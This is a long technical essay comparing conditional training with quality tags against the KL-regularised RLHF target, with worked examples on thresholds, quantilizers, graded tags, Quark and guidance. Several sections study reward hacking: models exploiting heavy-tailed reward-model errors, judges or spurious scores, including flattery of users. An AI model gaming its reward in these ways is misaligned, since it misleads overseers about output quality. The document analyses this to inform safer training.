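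A clean tag, which is applied to every correct text and no incorrect one, corresponds to the limit β → 0. The divergence KL(tagged, π*) is −ln μ, where μ is the probability that a text sampled from π* is correct. When μ is 90%, the divergence is 0.11 nats.

The two distributions still match exactly when labellers make errors, as long as the error rates depend only on whether the text is right. If labellers tag 90% of right texts and 5% of wrong ones, the tagged model's target is π* with β = 1/ln(0.90/0.05), or about 0.35. But if they tag confident-sounding wrong answers more often than hesitant ones, conditioning on the tag raises the probability of the confident ones relative to the hesitant ones, which π* does not do.

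Even when the targets agree, the two methods can lead a limited network to different results, both far from the target. Dymetman tested a tiny model that writes three symbols, where a sequence is right if the first and last symbols are the same. The model chooses its last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot represent the prior conditioned on being right. At β = 0.1, maximising the RLHF objective put 97% of the probability on one right sequence. The best fit under the next-token training objective kept much more variety, but only about 39% of its sequences were right, barely above the prior's 35%. Large networks are far less restricted, so the example shows how the two methods can diverge but not how much they do in practice.

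### When the corpus and the reference model differ

So far the tagged corpus has been a sample from the RLHF reference model π₀. If it comes from another distribution ρ, the matching condition becomes

p(good | x) ∝ [ π₀(x) / ρ(x) ] · exp(r(x)/β)

Without the correction in brackets, conditioning on the exponential tag gives a distribution proportional to ρ(x) · exp(r(x)/β). This is the RLHF optimum on π₀ for a different reward, r(x) + β · ln( ρ(x)/π₀(x) ), which adds a bonus for texts that are more common in the corpus than in the reference model. The odds between two texts are therefore off by a factor that does not depend on β.

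Suppose the corpus contains A, B and C in proportions 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, but the reference model assigns them probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At β = 1, conditioning on the uncorrected tag gives probabilities 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, whereas π* has 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Developers can recover π* by lowering A's tagging probability from 0.135 to 0.051 and leaving the other two unchanged. They then tag 15% of the corpus.

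The correction cannot restore texts missing from the corpus, so if C never occurs there, no tagging rule can give it any probability. The correction also becomes unstable for long texts, because a small difference between ρ and π₀ on each token compounds. If they differ by 1% on every token, always in the same direction, their ratio over 500 tokens is about 145.

Developers must also know both probabilities. Pandey and colleagues can include the ratio in their weights because their samples come from a known model. Liu and colleagues note that human preference datasets often contain responses from a mixture of unknown models, so they generate new responses. Luo and colleagues avoid the mismatch in their first stage by collecting feedback on responses from the reference model.

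Their second stage changes the prior again. The model generates responses to a favourable prompt, receives new feedback on them, and trains on the results, so ρ is now the distribution of the already tagged model. If developers repeated the exponential tag without correcting for the new prior, the second round would multiply the distribution by exp(r(x)/β) again. The target would be π* with β/2 after two rounds and β/n after n rounds. In the three-answer example, starting from β = 1, a second round would raise C's share from 34% to 66%.

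## What a hard classifier threshold changes

A tag can reproduce π* exactly only if it is assigned partly by chance. Korbak and colleagues used threshold tags, which involve no chance, so even a model that learns them perfectly has a different target from RLHF. Some consequences of this difference are useful.

### Truncation and tilting

Let q be the share of the prior's texts with a reward of at least t. Under a threshold tag, Bayes' rule gives

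p(x | good) = π₀(x) / q if r(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

A hard threshold truncates the prior. Texts that fail get probability zero, and every text that passes becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/q, so passing texts keep their relative probabilities. π* instead tilts the prior, multiplying each text's probability by exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which rises smoothly with reward and never reaches zero.

In the three-answer example, a threshold of t = 1 removes answer A and raises B from 0.30 to 0.75 and C from 0.10 to 0.25, so B is still three times as likely as C. Under π* with β = 1, B and C are nearly equal at 0.38 and 0.34, and A has probability 0.28. KL(tagged, π*) is 0.43 nats, but KL(π*, tagged) is infinite because the tagged model gives A zero probability. Truncation raises the average reward from 0.50 to 1.25, but the truncated model's KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats.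 Its value on the RLHF objective with β = 1 is therefore 0.33, which is worse than the unchanged prior's 0.50.

Choosing a different β barely narrows the gap. KL(tagged, π*) is smallest when both distributions have the same average reward. Here that happens at β ≈ 0.76, where π* is (0.195, 0.360, 0.445) and the divergence is still 0.41.

If people care only about whether a text passes, no distribution that always passes has a lower KL divergence from the prior than the truncated prior, as Dymetman showed for right-or-wrong rewards. If they care about r itself, the truncated prior diverges more than necessary, because π* reaches the same average reward with the lowest possible KL divergence. The excess equals KL(tagged, π*) at the matching β, which is 0.92 − 0.51 = 0.41 nats in the example.

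### The gap for normally distributed rewards

Real reward models give a wide range of scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normal, so a bell curve is a reasonable model of the prior's rewards. Here r is the reward in standard deviations from the prior's average, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

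Tagging the top fraction q of texts then gives an average reward of m = φ(t)/q, where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at the threshold t. The KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/q). Tilting by exp(r/β) shifts the whole bell curve toward higher reward by 1/β without changing its width, and gives a KL divergence of 1/(2β²). π* therefore reaches the same average reward m when β = 1/m, with a KL divergence of m²/2.

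| Text tagged | Threshold t | Average reward m | KL cost of the tag | KL cost of π* | Difference | Matching β | Share of π* below t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 1.25 | 21% |
| Top 25% | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 28% |
| Top 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 3.00 | 2.13 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 34% |
| Top 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 3.55 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 37% |

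(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

At the top 5%, the two distributions have the same average reward but different shapes. Tagged texts cluster just above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 1 for π*. A third of π*'s texts score below the threshold, but 17% score above 3, compared with 2.7% of tagged texts. With the same KL divergence as the tagged distribution, 3.00 nats, π* would have an average reward of 2.45.

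The difference grows slowly as the threshold rises. Even if only one text in a million gets the tag, it is 1.57 nats.

The hard threshold causes this gap, and other ways of selecting texts by reward can avoid it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced *Best-of-Poisson* sampling, which draws a random number of answers and returns the one with the highest reward. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its distribution is so close to the tilted one that the gap in KL divergence is negligible.

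### Hard and easy prompts

When texts are answers to prompts, a single threshold passes a different share of answers for each prompt. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on two prompts, with an average of 1 on an easy prompt and −1 on a hard one, and developers tag every answer with a reward of at least 1:

| Prompt | Answers that pass | Gain in average reward | KL cost | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
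| Easy | 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| Hard | 2.3% | 2.37 | 3.78 | 0.42 |

The tag changes the model's answers to the hard prompt far more than its answers to the easy one. The hard prompt also provides fewer tagged answers to learn from, only 23 out of 1,000, compared with about 500 out of 1,000 for the easy prompt. RLHF with a fixed β of 1 would raise the average reward by 1 on both prompts, with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats on each, because π* depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt.

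With β fixed, the KL divergence of π* from the base model depends on the spread of rewards. If the standard deviation on the hard prompt doubles to 2, that divergence rises from 0.5 to 2 nats. The divergence for the quality tag falls from 3.78 to 1.84 nats, because 16% of answers now pass the threshold.

With a pass-or-fail reward, a fixed β also produces a target with a lower pass rate on harder prompts. A β of 0.23 raises a pass rate of 10% to 90%, but it raises a pass rate of 1% only to 45%, with a KL divergence from the prior of 1.39 nats. The target of a threshold tag contains only passing answers on every prompt, so its KL divergence is 4.61 nats when 1% of the prior's answers pass.

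A global threshold is particularly hard to justify when the reward model is trained on human comparisons, which determine only the differences between rewards for answers to the same question. Adding five points to the reward of every answer to one question would not change π*, but it could move nearly all of those answers above the threshold.

Developers could instead place the threshold at each prompt's 85th percentile, where Wang and colleagues set their reference answer. This would tag 15% of the answers to every prompt and give a constant KL divergence of 1.90 nats, but the tag would no longer mark a fixed standard of quality. In the example, the 85th percentile on the hard prompt is a reward of about 0.04, well below the average reward on the easy prompt. When the reward has a meaningful absolute scale, such as the number of style errors in a program, developers may prefer a global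 threshold even though its effect is stronger on some prompts than on others.

### Threshold tags as quantilizers

AI safety researchers proposed truncation before it was applied to language models. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was concerned about agents that maximise a utility function missing something important. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her alternative, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of some ordinary distribution of actions, such as those a person might take.

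Prompting with a top-q tag quantilizes over texts, using π₀ as the ordinary distribution and r as the utility. The formal definition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also covers an action that straddles the cutoff. To keep exactly the top 20% in the three-answer example, developers would tag C every time and B a third of the time, so prompting with the tag would produce each with probability 0.5.

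The main attraction is a guarantee about harms that the reward leaves out. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E[ c(x) | good ] = Σ π₀(x) · c(x) / q ≤ E[ c(x) ] / q

where the sum runs over passing texts and the expectation on the right is over the prior. A top 10% tag can multiply the expected cost by at most 10, and a top 1% tag by at most 100. If one text in 10,000 from the prior contains dangerous advice that the reward model likes, at most one in 500 will contain it under a top 5% tag.

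π* has no such limit. In the normal example with β = 0.48, it multiplies the probability of a text with a reward of 2.5 by about 20, the same factor as the top 5% tag. At a reward of 4, the factor is about 456.

Taylor also proved that truncation gives the highest average reward if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, as explained in the forum post *when to use quantilization*. Prompting with a threshold tag therefore solves a reward-maximisation problem much like RLHF's, but with a hard cap on each text's probability ratio instead of a KL penalty.

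A family of penalties connects the two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and counts large probability ratios more heavily as α increases. When they limit this divergence instead, the optimum is generally proportional to

π₀(x) · (r(x) − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for texts with r(x) > t, and 0 for the rest

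where the divergence limit determines t. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes KL and the optimum becomes an exponential tilt. As α grows without limit, the exponent shrinks to zero and every text above the threshold gets the same factor, as with a threshold tag.

Citing quantilizers, Korbak and colleagues hypothesize that conditional training will exploit flaws in a reward model less than reinforcement learning does, because it has no incentive to keep improving the score once a text is good enough. The quantilizer guarantee supports this for moderate thresholds but weakens as the threshold rises. A tag for the top half of text can at most double a hidden harm, while a tag for the top 0.1% can multiply it by up to 1,000.

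The effects of tagging individual sentences also compound. If a model receives the good tag before each of ten sentences, and half of the possible continuations pass each time, the tags can raise the probability of a whole passage by up to a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Taylor likewise found that quantilizers behave poorly when they act repeatedly.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward leaves out harms but not large benefits. If the prior occasionally produces something very valuable that the reward model scores poorly, truncation removes it. Carey proves that when the missing part of the reward can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only copying the prior has any guarantee.

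He also tested quantilizers, trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty reward functions. One of these rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, when trained on the top 1% of demonstrations. On the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Discarding the lower-scoring demonstrations protected well against the faulty reward but improved on the data less reliably.

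### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty gives little protection when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows.

Suppose the chance that the prior produces a reward above x is 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion, and their average is 1,500. A model that produces such texts 1% of the time gains about 15 points of reward with a KL divergence from the prior of 0.15 nats. It can get the same gain by producing rewards above a million 0.001% of the time, which reduces the KL divergence to 0.0003 nats. Measured reward can be made arbitrarily high this way, so there is no best policy. If these high scores are errors, the model is no better than the prior despite its higher measured reward.

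A threshold tag has a well-defined target whenever some text passes, but Kwa and colleagues show that the tag can fail too. They write the reward as true quality plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of passing texts back down to the prior's level, because nearly all of them score high through error. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises indefinitely with the threshold.

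To compare the methods before that limit, suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward equals quality, except that one text in 1,000, chosen regardless of quality, mistakenly gets 100 extra points.

| Method | KL cost | Average quality | Texts with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Top 5% tag | 3.00 | 2.03 | 2% |
| Top 1% tag | 4.61 | 2.43 | 10% |
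| Top 0.1% tag | 6.91 | 0 | 100% |
| π*, β ≈ 14 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 53% |
| π*, β = 0.48 | 9.04 | 2.06 | 100% |

At the same KL divergence of 3.00 nats, the tag gains almost all the quality it would have gained from a perfect reward, while π* gains next to nothing because all of its divergence goes toward making texts with the mistake more likely. Comparing them at equal KL is relevant when developers adjust β to hold the divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note they often do. The top 0.1% tag, however, fails completely because its threshold separates the texts with the mistake from all the others.

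The last row looks good for π* because exp((quality + error)/β) is the product of a quality factor and an error factor, so an error independent of quality leaves the tilt on quality unchanged. This advantage depends on that independence. Texts that fool a reward model are often bad in other ways, and in that case a distribution made up entirely of them is a poor result.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored only about two points above Llama's average and was extremely improbable under Llama, so using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search may have missed other errors.

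Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores. As training with a KL penalty moved this model away from the reference model, its score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave steadier results. The transformation changes the size of rewards but not their order, so a tag for the top 5% would go to the same texts with or without it.

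### Classifier errors near and far above the threshold

Light-tailed errors can also do damage, depending on where they occur. Suppose a classifier adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every score in the normal example. The top 5% by noisy score then have an average true reward of 1.84 instead of 2.06. Many of the mistakes swap texts just above the threshold with texts just below it, which differ little in quality. π* loses just as much, also reaching only 1.84 at its original KL divergence of 2.13 nats, so uniform noise gives no reason to prefer either method.

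Classifier errors far above the threshold affect the tagged distribution and π* very differently. If a text that deserves a score of 3 gets a 6, the top 5% tag applies just as it would at 3. Under π* with β = 0.48, the error multiplies the text's weight by about 490. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that inaccuracy among the highest rewards has by far the largest effect on a model trained toward the tilted distribution. With such errors, the model can look acceptable near the prior, but its win rate collapses as it moves away.

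*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose prior probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives acceptability a weight of 60% and a spurious score a weight of 40%. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. With β = 0.02, π* gives the rare answer a probability of 86%, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 under the prior to 0.47. Applying a reward threshold of 0.5 to the prior instead removes the middle answer, gives the rare one a probability of 4%, and raises average acceptability to 0.88. But a threshold of 0.6 leaves only the rare answer, with an acceptability of 0.4. The tag therefore limits the effect of the spurious score only while plenty of good text also passes the threshold.

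Bad answers that pass the classifier do the most harm on hard prompts, where few of the prior's answers are good. Suppose a classifier passes 90% of good answers and 1% of bad ones. If half of the prior's answers to a prompt are good, 99% of the tagged answers are good. If only 0.5% are good, 31% of the tagged answers are, and a model that learns the tag perfectly will give bad answers most of the time.

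Checking a reward model on ordinary text may not reveal such errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to correct an automated judge with a limited number of expert labels. In its experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, the trained model still exploited the judge when the labelled samples came from the original model. It did so less when the labelled samples covered what an optimised model might produce.

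With a threshold tag, developers can easily find the right texts to check for flaws before they train anything, because the target contains only texts like those with the tag. If 5% of the corpus gets the tag, a flaw that appears in one of every 10,000 texts and always passes the classifier appears in one of every 500 tagged texts. In RLHF, the texts that the reward model misjudges most may be so rare under the prior that nobody sees one until training has made them common.

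## How finely to grade and how much text to tag

Developers can make tags finer by adding levels between bad and good, or by tagging shorter stretches of text. Adding levels can bring a tagged model as close to π* as developers want, but only if they draw the requested level at random with the right weights. Tagging shorter stretches usually moves the model further from π*, because a tag on one sentence carries no information about what that sentence leads to.

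### Drawing the level at random

Suppose every text has a graded tag that records its reward exactly, and let p(v) be the share of the prior's texts with reward v. Prompting with the tag for v then gives the prior restricted to those texts:

p(x | v) = π₀(x) / p(v) if r(x) = v, and 0 otherwise

π* leaves the relative odds of texts with equal rewards unchanged, so it differs from the prior only in how often it uses each level. Substituting p(v) · p(x | v) for π₀(x) in the formula for π* gives

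π*(x) = Σᵥ w(v) · p(x | v), where w(v) = p(v) · exp(v/β) / Z

We can sample from π* by drawing a level v with probability w(v) and prompting with its tag. In the three-answer example, the prior has levels 0, 1 and 2 in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which are also the probabilities that π* gives to A, B and C.

A probabilistic tag can also reproduce π* exactly, but it builds β into the labels. Graded tags are assigned deterministically, and developers can change β after training.

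The tagged model can supply p(v), because it is trained to predict the tags as well as the text. When the texts are answers, the weights depend on how good the answers to each question tend to be, so the tag should come after the question. Adding v/β to each tag's log probability and renormalising gives w(v).

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used this procedure to play Atari games. They trained one network on recorded play from 41 games, at every level of skill. The original Decision Transformer placed the desired return before each observation, so a user had to choose it. Lee and colleagues placed it after the observation, where the network could predict it, and sampled the return R with a log probability of

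log p(R) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" used κ = 10 and returns from −20 to 100, so each extra point of return adds 10/120 to the log probability, the same tilt as in π* with β = 12 points. The network then chose an action given the sampled return, and sampled a new return at the next step.

Drawing a new return at each step is compatible with π*. Whatever the earlier steps were, π* reweights the possible remaining returns by the same exponential factor, so a new draw gives the next action its correct probability. This holds only if the game has no chance events, because otherwise the method treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Lee and colleagues also discarded the least likely returns and actions when sampling, which π* does not do.

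In 31 of the 41 games, their agent beat one that only imitated the same data. This is good evidence that tilting a predicted return improves play, but they did not measure how close the agent came to π*.

The same β produces a much stronger tilt in some games than in others. It favours the best return over the worst by a factor of only 1.5 in a game where returns run from 0 to 5, but by about 4,200 where they run from 0 to 100. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) criticises the shared exponential and instead uses each game's data to estimate the probability that play with a given return is expert play. In Amidar, the estimated curve looked more like a bell than an exponential. This correction may improve play, but the target is then no longer π*.

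### Always requesting the top level

In practice, users of graded tags often just ask for the highest level. The target is then the prior conditioned on that level, which is the limit of π* as β → 0. For any single level,

KL( p(x | v), π* ) = −ln w(v)

In the three-answer example at β = 1, always requesting level 2 gives a divergence of 1.07 nats from π*, and always requesting level 1 gives 0.97 nats. Finer grading increases this divergence. Splitting a level into ten parts of equal weight adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for a user who always requests the same part.

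A strong tilt toward high scores has nearly the same effect as requesting the top score. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) tested this on five text adventure games, using a coefficient α that plays the role of 1/β. With α = 0, the target scores were typical of the training data, and the model did poorly. With α = 10 or 20, it did as well as a model given each game's maximum score as its target, which a player would not normally know.

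Lee and colleagues also drew 128 returns from the untilted prediction and kept the highest, which worked about as well as their exponential tilt and needed no κ. It may therefore be hard to tell from game scores which distribution over levels an agent is using.

### How wide the bands can be

Most rewards are continuous, so each graded tag has to cover a band of rewards. Suppose every band has width Δ, and developers draw band b with its correct probability under π*, which is p(b) · E_b[exp(r/β)] / Z. Here E_b is the average over the prior's texts in the band. Call the resulting distribution m. It uses every band as often as π* does, but keeps the prior's odds inside each band, where π* favours higher rewards. For a text in band b,

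ln( m(x) / π*(x) ) = ln E_b[ exp(r/β) ] − r(x)/β

If the band runs from ℓ to ℓ + Δ, both terms on the right lie between ℓ/β and (ℓ + Δ)/β, so they differ by at most Δ/β. A KL divergence is an average of such log ratios, so KL(m, π*) and KL(π*, m) are both at most Δ/β. The same bound holds if developers weight each band in proportion to p(b) exp(c/β), where c is the band's midpoint.

For narrow bands the error is much smaller, because m overstates texts at the bottom of a band and understates those at the top. Averaging over m gives

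KL(m, π*) = Σ_b w(b) · ( ln E_b[ exp(r/β) ] − E_b[r]/β )

The bracket is approximately half the variance of r/β within the band. Rewards spread evenly over a width Δ have a variance of Δ²/12, so

KL(m, π*) ≈ Δ² / (24β²)

Even if the texts in each band gather at its two edges, Hoeffding's lemma (a bound on exponential averages) limits the error to Δ²/(8β²).

Bands as wide as β therefore give an error of about 0.04 nats, and bands half as wide give about 0.01. At Δ = β = 1, this lowers the RLHF objective by 0.04 of a reward point, a loss that Dandapanthula and colleagues call regret. With Lee and colleagues' one-point bands and β = 12, the estimated error is 0.0003 nats.

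In the example with normally distributed rewards, bands of width 1 at β = 1 leave an error of 0.038 nats. Six of these bands, from −2 to 4, contain 99.7% of π*'s probability. A threshold tag with the same average reward would mark the top 38% of texts and diverge from π* by 0.46 nats. So six bands, sampled with the right weights, remove more than 90% of the error left by a hard threshold.

A scale often ends in an open band, such as "everything above 2", and the bound does not apply to that band. At β = 1, the open band raises the total error only from 0.038 to 0.044 nats. At β = 0.48, more than half of π*'s probability lies above 2, and the band alone contributes 0.20 nats.

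### Fewer examples at each level

The calculations above assume that the network learns every level perfectly, but the levels that π* uses most may be rare in the corpus. With normally distributed rewards:

| Reward | Texts per 1,000 in the corpus | Share of π*, β = 1 | Share of π*, β = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 500 | 16% | 2% |
| 0 to 1 | 341 | 34% | 12% |
| 1 to 2 | 136 | 34% | 33% |
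| 2 to 3 | 21 | 14% | 35% |
| Above 3 | 1 | 2% | 18% |

At β = 0.48, 53% of the output should come from levels that make up about 2% of the corpus. Splitting the band from 2 to 3 into ten parts would leave about five texts per 1,000 in the lowest part and one per 2,000 in the highest. Bands of width β/2 already reduce the error to 0.01 nats, so there is little reason to grade more finely.

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove a bound on the return that an agent loses through imperfect training. The bound is proportional to 1/α, where α is the probability of the requested return in the data. They also construct a task with two routes, in which the agent is more likely to take the better route only if the user requests more than H/2 points, where H is the number of steps. Such a return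 appears in the data with probability at most 10^(−H/2), which for 20 steps is at most one run in ten billion. Any smaller whole number of points is more common on the worse route, so requesting it makes the agent favor that route.

However, a network does not have to learn each level separately. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a simple enough model can use low-return runs to learn about high-return ones. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence that models can use fine grades. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web pages preceded by a score for educational quality. With scores recorded to a tenth of a point, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of an untagged model trained on 100 billion. With only three levels, they saw no noticeable change. They left the score blank during testing, so the result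 shows how quickly the model learned, not whether it could produce text of a requested quality. A network can also share too much across levels. Zhou and Levine found that some policies largely ignore the requested level.

### Quark: equal groups and a different penalty

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) avoided levels with few texts by ranking the texts. They sampled texts from GPT-2, sorted them by reward and divided the ranking into equal groups, each with its own token. They used five groups to reduce toxicity and control sentiment, and eight to reduce repetition. They trained the model on all the groups, used the top group's token to generate new texts, added these to the pool and repeated the cycle.

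In the first round, with five groups and no penalty, the top token is a threshold tag for the best fifth of texts. Conditioning on it gives a KL divergence from the prior of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Nine groups would raise this to 2.20 nats. More groups therefore make the selection stricter without bringing the target closer to π*. In the experiments, more groups gave less toxic text that diverged further from the original model. The threshold also rises in later rounds because better texts enter the pool. If new texts replaced the pool completely, two rounds would select the top 4% of the original distribution. Quark keeps the old texts, so its threshold rises more slowly.

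Quark also has a KL penalty, but with the distributions in the opposite order from RLHF. At each token, training maximises the log probability of the tagged text minus 0.05 · KL(π₀, model). For a given opening, the best next-token distribution is

( p_top + 0.05 · π₀ ) / 1.05

where p_top is the distribution in the top group. This is a weighted average, with 95% from the top group and 5% from the original model, and not an exponential tilt. It stops any token from falling below about 5% of its original probability. A larger coefficient made the text more fluent but slightly more toxic.

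Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a KL penalty like that of RLHF. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt:

| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

These results make Quark a credible substitute for RLHF on this task, but they do not show that either method reached π*. In a separate comparison, training only on the top group reduced the toxicity rate from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the variety of word pairs fell by almost half. The lower groups were evidently useful training data, even though their tags were not used at generation.

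The same five tokens could come much closer to an RLHF target if users drew them at random. Suppose the reward is a text's quantile among the prior's answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each group then has a prior share of one fifth, so developers need not estimate p(v). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on quantile rewards, for which Z can be computed exactly as β · (exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.5, the weights for the five tokens are 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.26 and 0.38. Drawing tokens with these weights leaves an error of 0.007 nats, compared with 0.97 nats for always requesting the top token. Quantiles discard information about how much better one text is than another, which matters if the size of the original reward is meaningful.

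### One tag for a document or one for each sentence

Take a document of two sentences. It opens with S or T, equally often, and both are good sentences. A good second sentence follows S with probability 0.9 and T with probability 0.1. Developers could tag the whole document as good if both sentences are, or tag each sentence separately. For comparison, let the RLHF reward be the number of good sentences:

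| Distribution | Opens with S | Both sentences good | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Document tag | 90% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Sentence tags | 50% | 100% | 1.20 |
| π*, β = 1 | 68% | 73% | 0.11 |
| π*, β = 0.2 | 89% | 99% | 0.65 |

The document tag makes S nine times as likely as T because S more often leads to a wholly good document. With sentence tags, S and T remain equally likely because the first tag fits both equally well. The second tag then requires a good continuation even after T, where good continuations are rare. Both schemes produce only good documents, but sentence tags move the model 0.51 nats further from the prior.

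RLHF's reward applies to the whole text, so the probability π* gives S also depends on the continuation. As β shrinks, this probability approaches the one under the document tag, whereas perfectly learned sentence tags leave S at 50%.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same problem for rules that a program enforces while a model writes. Applying a rule step by step is exact only if each partial text is weighted by the average score of its possible completions. In the example, those weights are 0.9 for S and 0.1 for T. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a smaller example. If a model writes three random binary digits and exactly one must be 1, then 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3. Enforcing the rule digit by digit gives 1/4,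 1/4 and 1/2, because half the probability goes to an opening 1, which has only one valid continuation.

Loula and colleagues correct the error by generating drafts in parallel, similar to the runs in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, and weighting each draft by how much acceptable text can follow it. On tasks that included writing Python code and database queries, the methods whose outputs came closest to the correct distribution also performed best.

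A model trained with sentence tags can provide similar weights, because it predicts each tag before writing the sentence. The probability it gives to the next tag being good should be 0.9 after S and 0.1 after T. Weighting drafts by these probabilities would recover the 9 to 1 preference.

Korbak and colleagues used simpler rules. For Python style, they blocked the bad tag and let the model insert good tags before new lines. For toxicity and personal information, they supplied one good tag at the start and then blocked both tags. They had left a random 1% of training sentences untagged, so a network that learned this data perfectly would treat the untagged later sentences as ordinary text, and in the example only half of its second sentences would be good. Their models still wrote little toxic text, which suggests that the first tag's influence lasted or that good sentences usually lead to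 more good sentences.

However, document tags can label a lot of good text as bad. If documents have 20 sentences and each sentence is independently good with probability 0.9, only 12% of documents are entirely good. The other 88% get the bad tag even though they are mostly good. Sentence tags would mark 90% of the sentences as good and show the model which ones are bad. This may help explain why Korbak and colleagues got better results with sentence tags.

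Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, used segments of intermediate length, 128 tokens. They described each segment with 844 features of its content, so the description could change within a document. Shorter segments would have needed more memory and training time. When nobody steers the model, it predicts the next segment's features and conditions on a selection of the most and least likely ones. It does not draw whole sets of features from their joint distribution, so it is not guaranteed to reproduce even the prior.

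A graded document tag avoids the loss of foresight without requiring a perfect document. If the tag records the number of good sentences, the correct weights at β = 1 are 0.73 for two and 0.27 for one. S opens 90% of documents with two good sentences and 10% of those with one, so drawing the tag at random with these weights gives S its correct share of 68%.

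## Making the conditioning stronger or weaker at generation

Drawing graded tags at random lets developers change β after training. With guidance, they can do this using a single good tag. They compare the model's predictions with and without the tag, then exaggerate or shrink the difference. If guidance is applied to whole texts, the resulting distribution is easy to calculate, and with the right tag it equals π*. But language models apply guidance one token at a time, which generally gives a different distribution.

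### The guidance formula

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance in 2022 for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Applied to a quality tag, its target is proportional to

π₀(x)^(1−w) · p(x | good)^w

where w is the guidance weight. Setting w = 0 gives the prior, w = 1 gives plain conditioning on the tag, and a larger w goes beyond it. If we write p(x | good) as π₀(x) · p(good | x) / p(good), the exponents of π₀ add up to one and p(good)^w cancels on rescaling:

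π₀(x)^(1−w) · p(x | good)^w ∝ π₀(x) · p(good | x)^w

Guidance raises the tag's likelihood to the power w and leaves the prior unchanged. It needs no separate classifier, because the network's predictions with and without the tag together imply p(good | x). The network must learn to predict without the tag, so Frans and colleagues drop the tag from 10% of their training examples.

With an exponential tag, p(good | x)^w is proportional to exp(w · r(x)/β), so guidance with weight w replaces β with β/w. In the three-answer example, a tag built for β = 1 gives the answers probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Guidance with w = 2 changes these to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as π* at β = 0.5.

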